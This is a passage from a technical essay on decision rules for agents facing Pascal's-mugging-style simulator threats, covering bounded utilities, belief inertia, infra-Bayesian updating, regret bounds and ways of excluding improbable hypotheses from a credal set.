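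*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a resolution to ignore blackmail would deal with Yudkowsky's stranger but not with Bostrom's mugger, who threatens nobody. The plain maxmin rule also treats the two cases differently. If Pascal follows maxmin and his credal set contains the ordinary hypothesis that the mugger is lying, he keeps his wallet whatever the mugger promises. But the stranger can get five dollars from a maxmin agent by threatening one death rather than an astronomical number, if the agent minds that death more than losing the money.

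The weighted rule is vulnerable to both hostile and rewarding simulators, so it needs both a lower and an upper bound on utility. With Pascal's probabilities, any upper bound below the value of 10 quadrillion happy days would lead him to refuse the mugger's offer.

Upper bounds also protect agents that use other decision rules, even without weights. With {N, R}, a ceiling of 1 keeps the reward below the threshold of 1.6 for minimax regret and the equal-weight Hurwicz rule, so both choose Work. If D is also in the set, the Hurwicz rule needs a ceiling no higher than 0.9. Minimax regret needs a floor above −0.5 as well as a ceiling to still choose Work when O is included.

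### What a bound costs

There is no obvious basis for choosing the bound. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers setting the ceiling at the most pleasure an agent could feel in a lifetime, but that figure would be wrong as soon as someone upgraded the agent or extended its life. The mugger succeeds if the ceiling is too high, but if it is too low, an immortal agent might reach it after a million years and then starve because no further act would be worth anything. In a discussion titled *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant suggested that designers could build agents with bounded utilities. Another replied that the bounds are arbitrary and that wide ones don't prevent the mugging, which agrees with the last row of the table.

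The problem of the starving immortal arises only if the agent can reach the utility ceiling. If utility approaches the ceiling without reaching it, the agent always has something to gain. But the gains in utility become tiny, so an agent close to the ceiling would give up enormous improvements to avoid a very small risk to what it already has.

One could instead use the weights to set the floor just high enough for the agent to refuse the threats it ought to refuse. This gives a definite number, but wanting the agent to refuse is not a reason to think that all losses at or beyond that number are equally bad.

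Some of the losses that a floor cuts off may be real. Suppose there is good evidence for a one in a thousand chance of a flood that would cause a loss of 1,000,000, and the agent could prevent the damage by spending the day working on a dyke, losing 0.7. The expected loss from ignoring the flood is about 1,000. With a floor of −100, the agent calculates it as about 0.1, which is less than 0.7, so it goes to work as usual. The floor applies to floods and simulators alike, because both appear in the calculation only as a probability and a loss.

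In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas study how far this problem can be avoided. They begin with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket works with a probability below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

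If a theory counts every exchange as an improvement and "better than" is transitive, it implies that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call such a theory reckless. A theory is timid if it counts some exchange as no improvement, however large the prize becomes. The only other option is to deny transitivity. Someone who maximises expected value is timid if they place an upper bound on value, and reckless otherwise.

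Beckstead and Thomas note that the same trilemma arises for bad outcomes, where timidity requires a lower bound. An agent whose utilities have a floor of −5 prefers a 50% chance of losing 1,000 to a 51% chance of losing 6, since both losses count as 5. It also prefers a 90% chance of losing 1,000 to a certain loss of 6. An agent whose designers added a floor to make it safe would therefore take extreme risks once things were going badly. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible. They also doubt that value has a lower bound, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

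They also object that bounds make choices depend too heavily on events the agent cannot affect. If value has an upper bound and wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world may already be close to the bound. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost no value. Similarly, if value has a lower bound, an agent that learned of enormous suffering far away would have hardly any reason to prevent more of it here. Counting only nearby events would stop remote galaxies from mattering, but they reply that it is just as strange for a choice to depend so heavily on nearby things it doesn't affect.

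An agent with bounded utilities may still base its choices on improbable hypotheses. In an example called "Lingering doubt", the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite rule out that earlier generations forged them. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are forged. If the records are true, the world is already so near the upper bound that the first policy adds almost no utility, so the second may have the higher expected value. An agent could likewise act on a simulator hypothesis just because its actions would make more difference to utility if that hypothesis were true.

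### Living without a bound

Recklessness has problems that are at least as serious. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 units of utility with probability one half, 4 with probability one quarter, 8 with probability one eighth, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, so it is better than any outcome it could actually yield, and whoever plays it would always want to swap the winnings for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either ranks some gamble above all of its possible outcomes or violates a more basic principle, that an option which turns out at least as well whatever happens is at least as good. According to *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Aumann argued for bounded utilities on the grounds that without them, however small the chance of winning, some prize would be worth risking a long and happy life for.

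Infinite rewards make all acts tie, much as unlimited punishments did. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* observes that for every possible act there could be a god who rewards it with infinite utility, so every act has infinite expected utility, even the obviously stupid ones.

This trilemma is about prospects with known probabilities. A maxmin agent faces it for those prospects too, because it maximises expected utility when every distribution in its set gives the same probabilities. The agent doesn't face the trilemma when its set allows a simulator any probability from 0 to 1, because it then ignores promises and treats threats as certain. It has to choose between being timid and being reckless about threats only when weights or a cap limit them.

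Some people would rather leave utilities unbounded and assign lower probabilities to larger stakes. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replied to Bostrom that the chance of payment should fall as the promised sum rises, as Pascal himself says early in the story. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* discusses a version for threats proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others, so the chance of being one of them should be something like one in 20 quadrillion, which offsets the size of the threat.

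A penalty proportional to the stakes would defeat any single mugger, but not an endless series of them. If simulators threaten 2, 4, 8 and more people, without limit, and the weight halves each time the number doubles, each threat adds the same amount to the expected loss and the total is infinite again. The penalty would have to be steeper, but *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues against steeper penalties because they make the agent inconsistent. The agent might refuse to pay $20 for one large promise, yet pay a penny 2,000 times for small promises that add up to the same amount.

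A penalty that matches the size of a claim can also outweigh strong evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, then snaps their fingers and produces a giant silhouette. An agent with such a penalty would still believe the offer was bogus. For a maxmin agent, the penalty would also have to hold under every distribution in the credal set, since a single distribution without it would bring back the unlimited loss.

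An agent that is fairly sure its utilities should have a floor may still be unable to keep one. Suppose it is uncertain which theory of value is correct and handles this uncertainty like any other, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to show that, if the agent also respects every preference its theories share, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, with a positive weight on each. One unbounded theory makes the sum unbounded, however little credence the agent gives it. The agent could avoid this by following only the theory it finds most credible, as the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman recommend, but it would then have to ignore the others even where its favourite theory is indifferent.

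## What experience can and cannot correct

Weights and bounds limit how much a simulator hypothesis can influence a choice, but they don't rule it out. Evidence might rule it out. An agent that has worked for a thousand mornings without punishment seems to have learned something about whether a simulator punishes work. How much it has learned depends on what would trigger the punishment and on how many possibilities the agent allowed at the start.

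### Why a mimic survives the evidence

Suppose N, the ordinary hypothesis, starts with weight $w_N$ and a mimic M starts with weight $w_M$. When the agent observes x, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to x, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The new ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{w_M}{w_N}\cdot\frac{P_M(x)}{P_N(x)}$$

Until the trigger occurs, a mimic gives every observation the same probability as N does, so the second fraction is 1 and the ratio of M's weight to N's stays the same. If M began with a hundredth of N's weight, it still has a hundredth after ten thousand observations. M's share of the total weight can even rise. Suppose N starts at 0.5, M at 0.005, and wrong theories about the weather share the rest. Once the data have refuted those theories, N has about 0.99 and M about 0.0099.

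Experience can separate N from a hypothesis that mimics it only when the mimic's trigger occurs. Let M_n be the hypothesis that a simulator ruins the agent on its nth day of work. Surviving that day refutes M_n but leaves the ratio of each later mimic's weight to N's unchanged. An agent that weights its hypotheses still benefits, because the weights of all the M_n add up to at most one, so the total weight of the mimics not yet refuted shrinks towards zero as the agent goes on working. If M_n starts with a weight of 0.1 × 2⁻ⁿ, the mimics together start with 0.1 and have about 0.0001 after ten days. But ten ordinary days are no evidence against a simulator who is waiting for something else, such as the first day on which the agent's work really matters.

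An agent that takes one minimum over N and all the M_n waits on the first morning because of M_1, so it never makes the observation that would refute M_1. Even if it worked and survived, there would always be another mimic that gives Work a value of 0. Dropping hypotheses that fit the data badly wouldn't help either, since a mimic fits exactly as well as N.

### Threats an agent can afford to test

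Some threats are much easier to deal with. Suppose the simulator in W punishes the agent every time it works, starting with the first, and each punishment takes away only that day's utility. The agent has 100 days. It could work on the first day, keep working if it isn't punished, and wait for the other 99 days if it is.

| Plan | Total under N | Total under W |
|---|---|---|
| Wait every day | 50 | 50 |
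| Try Work once, then decide | 90 | 49.5 |

An agent that runs the trial loses 0.5 at worst and gains 40 at best. An agent that weights its hypotheses runs it unless it gives W a weight above about 0.988. An agent that minimises regret also runs it, because its largest shortfall is 0.5 if it does and 40 if it doesn't.

A maxmin agent waits, because its worst case is 50 if it waits and 49.5 if it runs the trial. It would also wait if it had a million days, since the trial's worst case would still be half a unit lower. So a maxmin agent with a fixed credal set can refuse a decisive test that lowers its worst case only slightly, even if it would certainly survive the test.

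For an agent willing to experiment, a delay before the punishment makes little difference as long as each punishment is small. If the simulator leaves the agent alone for 30 days, the agent earns 12 more than it would have by waiting, then loses 0.5 on the day it discovers the punishment. Delaying the punishment helps the simulator only if the punishment is large or the agent is slow to react to it.

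### Belief inertia

A credal set can also be so wide that strong evidence makes no difference, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley described it, and the philosophers James Joyce and Aron Vallinder have since discussed it.

Take a coin of unknown bias. One convenient family of priors works as if the agent had already seen s imaginary tosses, a fraction t of them heads. After n real tosses with k heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is

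$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}$$

Before any real toss, the probability of heads is t. An agent that allows every t between 0 and 1 therefore starts completely ignorant about the next toss. If it fixes s at 2 and then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, its range for the probability of heads narrows to between 0.686 and 0.706.

But an agent that wants to exclude nothing has no reason to fix s. If its set includes every s, it includes a prior equivalent to ten million imaginary tosses, almost all tails. After the same data, that prior still gives heads a probability of nearly 0, and a prior with almost all heads gives it a probability of nearly 1. The agent's range of probabilities for heads is therefore as wide as it was before the first toss. A million real tosses wouldn't narrow it, because the set always includes a prior with enough imaginary tosses to outweigh the real ones.

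Walley suggested fixing s. This makes learning possible, but the agent must then decide in advance how much the coin tosses can change its beliefs. Joyce thinks that a completely ignorant agent should not expect to learn, because learning requires some prior view of how data ought to change one's beliefs. Vallinder argues that this failure to learn is much more general than people had realised, and that it is hard to avoid without giving up the idea that the set should contain every probability function the evidence permits.

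The same thing happens with a simulator hypothesis that isn't a mimic, such as O, the hypothesis that a simulator punishes everything except Obey. If the agent allows O any initial probability strictly between 0 and 1, the odds on O can be any positive number. Evidence a million times likelier under N divides all those odds by a million, but the results still include every positive number. Capping O's initial probability, even at 0.9, would let the same evidence lower the highest odds from 9:1 to 9:1,000,000. But a mimic with the same cap would keep its highest probability of 0.9, because no evidence favors N over it.

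How much an agent can learn also depends on what it thinks the adversary controls. Appel contrasted two hypotheses about a coin whose tosses the agent has to predict. In the first, the adversary picks the coin's bias once, before the first toss. The agent can then use Laplace's rule of succession, which is the formula above with s = 2 and t = 1/2, and do well in the long run whatever the bias is. In the second, the adversary picks a new bias before each toss. No strategy helps, because the earlier tosses carry no information about the next one. A simulator who decides afresh every morning whether to punish work is like the second adversary, so the agent can't learn from experience what the simulator will do tomorrow.

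### When the adversary makes its choice

Evidence can even make a maxmin agent's position worse. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, repeat an example of Walley's in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is one half. After the agent sees the first toss, whether heads or tails, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1, a widening that statisticians call dilation.

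Dilation can reverse a choice. In another of their examples, the agent has to predict a number that is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. It first sees a signal that may be related to the number in any way. If it plans ahead, the best worst-case plan is to ignore the signal and always predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. If it instead conditions every distribution in its set on the signal and then applies the maxmin rule, it tosses a coin between 0 and 1 and expects to be wrong half the time, even though it knew before seeing the signal that this would happen.

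The same structure can arise with a simulator. Suppose the agent knows that the simulator punishes work on a third of days, and suspects that the choice of days is related to whether the dawn is red. Working every day is worth 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 on average, which is better than 0.5 for waiting. But if the agent sees a red dawn, its set includes a distribution on which the simulator punishes work on exactly the red days, so Work has a minimum of 0 and the agent waits. If the agent sees that the dawn isn't red, the set includes a distribution on which the simulator punishes work on exactly the days without a red dawn, so the agent also waits.

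Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by treating the problem as two different games against a bookie. If the bookie must choose a distribution before anyone sees the signal, the agent should stick to the plan it made in advance. If the bookie chooses after seeing the signal, the agent should condition on it, because the signal has also helped the bookie, possibly more than it has helped the agent. In the example, a simulator who fixed its rule long ago can't have made both red and other dawns fatal, since it punishes only a third of days. A simulator who sees the dawn before picking the most harmful rule can make either kind fatal, so the agent is right to wait. The agent may be unable to find out which kind of simulator it faces. Planning in advance and conditioning on the signal agree when the set of distributions contains every combination of the probabilities it allows for the signal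 with the probabilities it allows after each signal.

Infra-Bayesian agents update in a way that protects the plan they made in advance. As Aryal and colleagues describe it, the agent works out, for each distribution, what its plan would have earned in the cases that an observation rules out, and adds this to the value of the cases that remain. Suppose the dawn is red, and the agent had planned to work on other days. If two dawns in three are red and the simulator punishes work only on the others, waiting is worth 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.33, its lowest value under any distribution in the set. Working is worth 0.6 under all of them, so the agent works. This is the right choice if the simulator has already fixed its rule, but could be a bad mistake if the simulator hasn't.

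### What a regret bound guarantees

Learning theorists usually state what an agent can learn as a regret bound. The bandit problems that Kosoy studies run for T rounds. In each round the agent chooses an act, nature picks a distribution from the credal set that belongs to that act, and the agent observes an outcome and receives a reward. The agent doesn't know which credal sets belong to which acts, only that the right assignment is one of a known class of hypotheses. If the true hypothesis assigns the set K(a) to act a, the regret is

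$$T\max_a\min_{P\in K(a)}E_P[r(a)]\;-\;G$$

Here r(a) is the reward from act a, and G is the lowest expected total reward to which nature can limit the agent while staying within the sets. Nature can use the whole history to do this. If a bound on the shortfall grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

The regret bound compares an agent's total with what it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis, so it is weaker than it may sound. Suppose a simulator really can punish work, so that the set for Work includes both 0.9 and 0. The best guarantee is then 0.5 a day, from waiting. An agent that works for 1,000 days and earns 0.9 each day is 400 ahead of that guarantee. If the simulator then starts punishing it every day, the agent can keep working for another 800 days before its total drops below what waiting would have earned. No regret bound of this kind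 rules this out, although a sensible agent would stop much sooner.

Kosoy gives an algorithm called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound", which goes through these steps:

1. Keep a list of hypotheses that are still credible, starting with all of them.
2. Find the hypothesis on the list whose maxmin value is highest, and the act that attains it.
3. Repeat that act until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the list substantially.
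4. Remove the hypotheses that disagree with the average by more than a set tolerance, and return to step 2.

The agent is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Given {N, W}, it would start with N, because N guarantees 0.9 and W only 0.5. It would therefore go to work and find out about W. The drawback of this optimism is that the agent would also test promises of reward. Given {N, R} and a reward of 5, it would copy digits until the missing reward had ruled R out.

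For the class that Kosoy studies, the regret of this algorithm is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\,d^2k^{5/6}\sqrt{T}+d^2\Delta$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, k is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the expected outcome, and Δ is the range of the rewards. The number ρ measures the size of the hypotheses, and σ is small when a credal set only grazes the edge of the space of possible outcomes. With 100 times as many rounds, the leading term grows tenfold, so the average shortfall falls to about a tenth. The number of acts doesn't appear, and it may be infinite.

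The class is quite restricted. Each credal set must consist of all the distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain linear equations, and the coefficients must depend on the unknown parameters in a simple way. Kosoy's example of a case that fits is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The total number of trips residents make to the beach and the cinema has a fixed but unknown average, while their choice between the two may vary for any reason, including the lights. A hypothesis that only requires an act's expected reward to be at least 0.3 doesn't fit, because it is an inequality, and simple examples of this kind often have poor regret bounds. The rewards must also be bounded, and widening their range to include a worse punishment weakens the guarantee in proportion.

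Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cover much more general classes, with rewards between 0 and 1. Their analysis uses a quantity that measures how well an agent can choose acts that either have low regret or help to tell the hypotheses apart. For the linear problems just described, they reduce the regret bound's dependence on the number of dimensions from d² to d. They also treat tasks made up of many episodes, each with h steps, s possible states and m possible acts. For T episodes, the regret bound is of order $h\sqrt{s^3mT}$, again up to logarithmic factors, where the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. They don't give an efficient algorithm for achieving these bounds.

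Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, because a vague one and a precise one may both allow what actually happens. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis therefore does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. So if the world is ordinary and N belongs to a class the agent can learn, the agent will eventually average close to 0.9, however many hostile hypotheses the class also contains, and without having to refute them all.

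Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case with a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret is about √T. In this case, the acts and outcomes each fill a ball, and the reward is linear. No algorithm can improve on √T here except by logarithmic factors, because the case includes an older problem with a known lower bound of that order. Kosoy and Pathak also report that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient algorithm.

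Kosoy and Pathak's simpler warm-up algorithm shows how such a learner treats threats. It repeats one act for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the region it currently thinks nature can reach, it enlarges the region. With a million rounds, it would use blocks of 10,000. Its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The learner assumes nature can do roughly what it has already done, and revises that assumption after each surprise. It may never discover everything nature could do, including the attack of a mimic that never strikes, but Kosoy and Pathak note that such gaps are harmless because the learner doesn't need to know about moves nature never makes.

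### Punishments that cannot be undone

That way of learning works only if the agent survives every surprise. Hypothesis W* is the same as W, except that the simulator responds to the first day of work by permanently ruining the agent, with utility 0 on that day and every day after. If the agent first works on day K of T, its regret is at least 0.4(K − 1) under N, for the days it spent waiting, and 0.5(T − K + 1) under W*, for the days it lost. Observations before day K are the same under both hypotheses, so the agent can't make K depend on which one is true. Choosing K at random doesn't help much either. The larger of the two expected regrets is smallest when the agent waits on average for five ninths of its life. That regret is 2T/9, or about 0.22 a day, however long the agent lives.

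If W* were fitted into a bandit problem, where the bounds hold, the guarantee would be true but worthless. Each act in a bandit problem has a single credal set for all rounds. After the ruin, every act brings 0, including Wait, so every act's set would have to include 0. The maxmin value of the true hypothesis would then be 0, and the agent would have no regret whatever it did.

Episodes avoid the problem in a different way, because each one starts afresh and a punishment can't outlast the episode in which it occurs. All these theorems therefore assume, in some form, that the agent gets another chance, but people who fear a simulator usually worry that they won't get one. An agent can't learn to solve this problem on its own, though it may be able to if someone else makes the risky choices, as a mentor does in Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's convergence results.

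### Experiments so far

Aryal and colleagues have tested infra-Bayesian agents only on small problems. In their experiment with a trapped slot machine, the machine that pays more often also occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000 if the world is risky. They also tested "greedy" Bayesian agents, which always chose the machine with the higher expected payoff, and agents that used Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current weights and acts as if it were true.

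| Risky worlds | Agent | Weight on risk | Catastrophe rate | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 4.8 |
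| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 6.8 |

Agents with a badly wrong weight could in principle have corrected it from experience. A loss of 1,000 is impossible in a safe world, so a single one proves that the world is unsafe. But the agent gets that evidence only by suffering the loss, and the extra exploration in Thompson sampling made almost no difference. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped machine. With those figures, an agent that chose the trapped machine on every pull would have a 37% chance of never seeing a catastrophe.

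The infra-Bayesian agent had the opposite problem. In mostly safe worlds, it hardly ever used the better machine, so it gathered almost no evidence that the machine was safe. A maxmin agent facing {N, W} stays at home for the same reason.

Aryal and colleagues also ran Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy and is right with a probability that they varied from 0.5 to 1. Taking one box is better than taking both only when that probability exceeds 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes at each setting, the agent consistently picked the better policy. It had nothing to learn because the designers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

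None of the experiments included a simulator hypothesis. The predictor comes closest, since it responds to the agent's policy, but it does so by a rule that the agent knows. The trapped machine isn't a mimic, because it is dangerous from the first pull. An agent that loses 1,000 also still plays the next round. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret bounds are still linear, so its average shortfall is not yet guaranteed to disappear with experience.

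## Leaving hypotheses out of the set

No observation can rule out a mimic before its trigger occurs, but the agent's designers can leave it out of the credal set from the start. Soares thought that users of the maxmin rule always leave something out, and that they choose what to leave out arbitrarily. To answer him, a designer needs a reason for leaving out a hypothesis other than that the agent behaves better without it.

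### Keeping the most probable hypotheses

An agent that weights its hypotheses can keep the heaviest ones and ignore the rest. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent. It has a countable list of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, and it updates their weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes models from heaviest to lightest until their total weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

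Simulator hypotheses with very little weight usually drop out of the set. Under the simplicity prior, O had about a millionth of N's weight, far too little to make a 95% cut. But a simulator hypothesis that is included matters as much as N, and whether it is included depends on how the agent counts hypotheses.

Suppose N has weight 0.94, W (a simulator punishes Work) has weight 0.035, and a harmless alternative, under which every act has the same value as under N, has weight 0.025. Suppose also that W is divided into ten variants with weight 0.0035 each, and that the simulator sends a different message with the punishment in each variant.

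| Model taken | W as one hypothesis | Total | W as ten variants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N, 0.94 | 0.94 | N, 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Next | W, 0.035 | 0.975, stop | harmless alternative, 0.025 | 0.965, stop |

Dividing W into ten variants switches the agent from waiting to working, because the cut removes all ten, even though the total probability of punishment is still 3.5%. The cut therefore fails a requirement similar to the one in Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, which is that rational credence must not depend on irrelevant differences in how someone presents a situation.

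Cohen and Hutter define a world-model only in terms of observations and rewards, which prevents the crudest forms of splitting. Two variants that differ only in a name the simulator never reveals count as one model, but variants with different messages still count separately.

Splitting a hypothesis can also bring a punisher into the set. If N has weight 0.96 and the punisher W has 0.04, a 95% cut keeps only N, because it adds models from heaviest to lightest until they hold 95% of the weight. But if N is split into 32 versions of 0.03 each, which disagree about the weather on some day next year, W becomes the heaviest model and is added first.

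A mimic can enter the set even when the agent learns nothing about simulators. Suppose N has weight 0.80, a harmless alternative 0.155 and a mimic 0.045. Together, N and the alternative exceed 95%, so the mimic stays out. If the data then refute the alternative, N's weight rises only to about 0.947 and the mimic's to 0.053. N alone falls short of 95%, so the mimic enters the set.

A designer could avoid the counting problem by ignoring, for each act, the worst results up to a total weight of 5%. The calculation for Work would then leave out W's 3.5%, however it is divided. But the agent would ignore different hypotheses for different acts, so it would no longer use a single credal set, and a punisher with a weight of 5.1% would still count in full.

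An agent has a good reason, independent of simulators, to consider probable hypotheses before improbable ones. It is harder to find a reason for setting β at 95%. Cohen and Hutter use β to tune the agent's pessimism, and their safety guarantee requires designers to set it high enough. A defender can fairly reply that designers choose β before anyone describes a particular threat, so they can't tailor it to that threat, but this doesn't settle how to divide the hypotheses.

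### Keeping hypotheses that fit the data

The counting problem disappears if the agent ignores the weights and judges each hypothesis only by how well it predicted the data. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defines maximum-likelihood updating for sets of priors. After an observation, the agent keeps only the priors that gave that observation the highest probability and updates them by Bayes' rule. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) describes this rule and full Bayesian updating, which discards no priors, as opposite extremes.

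The threshold rule in Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, lies between them. Given data x, their agent keeps hypothesis i if

$$P_i(x)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\max_j P_j(x)$$

where α is above 0 and at most 1. The agent repeats the test after every observation, so a hypothesis it discarded can return if later data favour it.

This test removes simulators who would probably have acted by now. It never removes a mimic, because a mimic assigns the data the same probability as N does, so it passes even when α is 1. Cheng's own rule shrinks the whole set towards its best-fitting members, much as Kosoy shrank a set to imitate the Hurwicz rule. When all members fit equally well, Cheng's rule leaves the set unchanged.

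A threshold cures belief inertia, but it can overcorrect. In *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, Heyen (2017) describes an urn with one black ball, one white ball and a third of unknown colour. The agent starts with every possible probability that the third ball is black. After drawing a black ball, an agent with α = 4/5 discards every prior that gave that draw a probability below 8/15. Once updated, the remaining priors put the probability that the third ball is black between 3/4 and 1. A Bayesian who started at 1/2 would be at 2/3, so after one draw the cautious agent is more confident than the Bayesian. Heyen attributes this to the rule's bias toward extreme priors.

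The same overreaction makes the agent easier to bribe. Suppose the set is {N, R}, the promised reward is 5, and a red dawn is twice as likely under R as under N. At first the agent allows R any probability from 0 to 1, so under the maxmin rule it ignores the promise. After one red dawn, the cut at 4/5 discards every prior that gave R less than 0.6. Updating the remaining priors raises R's lowest probability from 0 to 0.75, far above the 0.146 needed for the agent to obey. A Bayesian who had given R a probability of one in a million would raise it only to about two in a million.

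A lower threshold makes one coincidence less decisive, but a simulator hypothesis can fit the data better than N by any margin. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin ten times. N gives the resulting sequence a probability of 1/1,024, while the hypothesis that a simulator fixed the coin to produce exactly that sequence gives it a probability of 1. A permissive set contains such a hypothesis for every possible sequence, so any threshold above 1/1,024 discards N and keeps the hypothesis that matches the observed tosses.

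A complexity penalty would fix this. Specifying the ten tosses takes ten bits, so a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each bit divides the weight by 1,024, which exactly cancels the advantage.

Epstein and Schneider's model keeps some threats for a different reason. It separates fixed features of the world, which the agent tries to learn, from features that vary in ways the agent doesn't understand. In one of their examples, every urn contains five balls. A single coin toss sets the colour of one ball, which is the same in every urn. A new administrator chooses the other four for each urn and must include at least one of each colour. Even if the agent learns that the fixed ball is black, the next administrator may choose only one more black ball, so the lowest probability of drawing black never rises above 2/5, however often black has come up.

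The agent may discard hypotheses about what past administrators did, but it keeps every possibility for what the next one might do, as it would for a simulator who makes a new decision each morning.

### Defending the threshold

Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, call Epstein and Schneider's threshold "somewhat arbitrary". One possible defence is that, in a simple case, the rule keeps exactly the parameter values that a standard likelihood-ratio test with critical value −2 log α wouldn't reject. The common 5% test corresponds to an α of about 0.147. Statisticians use the 5% level for questions that have nothing to do with simulators, so nobody can have chosen it to exclude simulator hypotheses, but it is still a convention.

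Epstein and Schneider concede that they have no axioms for this part of their model, and defend it as psychologically plausible. They add that Bayesian modellers are in much the same position, because the Bayesian axioms don't determine the prior or the family of distributions either. This is a reasonable reply to a Bayesian critic, but a designer deciding whether to exclude a particular threat still needs a judgement that neither theory supplies.

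Some philosophers offer a more ambitious reason for leaving hypotheses out. Everyone discards a distribution that gave the evidence zero probability, and they suggest treating distributions that gave it a very low probability as unreliable too. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) reply that discarding the zero-probability distributions needs no idea of reliability, since Bayes' rule can't be applied when the evidence had a prior probability of zero. They also ask supporters of the proposal to explain what they mean by "reliable".

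Peden and colleagues agree that the cut lets a completely ignorant agent learn, but they found no gain from it in a betting game. Agents watched tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and could bet on the next toss. An agent with a threshold of 0.75 earned no more than one that discarded nothing, and both earned less than a simple Bayesian when the coin was strongly biased. Both agents that used sets put three quarters of the weight on the best case, so the result doesn't directly show how a maxmin agent would do. Peden and colleagues chose 0.75 as a compromise, because raising the threshold makes the agent learn faster but preserves less of its initial uncertainty.

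In *Updating confidence in beliefs*, Hill (2022) describes an agent that keeps the conditional beliefs it is more confident in and gives up the others. Maximum-likelihood and full Bayesian updating are special cases of this rule. Confidence is the right kind of reason for leaving a hypothesis out, because an agent can be confident in a belief without considering what it would then do. But the data can't make an agent more confident in N than in a mimic, so any extra confidence in N must come from elsewhere, such as a preference for simple hypotheses.

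### An adversary with limited loss

*Safety cases for Pessimism* describes a way to train an AI agent using an adversary. The adversary learns a model of the world that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible, but the model's loss (prediction error) on the observations and rewards so far can't be much higher than the best model's. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. Designers can add a penalty for complexity to the loss, so that it measures both fit and simplicity. They make the agent more pessimistic by allowing the adversary's model a higher loss.

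One way to write the limit is

$$-\log_2 P_i(x)+\ell_i\ \le\ \min_j\left\{-\log_2 P_j(x)+\ell_j\right\}+c$$

where ℓ_i is the length of model i in bits and c is the extra loss the designers allow. Without the lengths, this is Epstein and Schneider's threshold with α equal to 2 to the power −c, and every mimic passes. With them, a mimic whose rule about copying digits takes 20 bits is 20 bits worse than N. An allowance of 10 excludes it and an allowance of 25 lets it in. A simulator with an 8-bit rule passes either way, so the threats that remain are the ones that are easy to state.

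Including the lengths also brings back the counting problem. If a model's length stands for its prior weight, W (weight 0.035) is 4.7 bits behind N (weight 0.94). If W is split into ten equally weighted variants, each is 8.1 bits behind N. An allowance of 6 bits therefore keeps W as a single hypothesis but excludes all ten variants.

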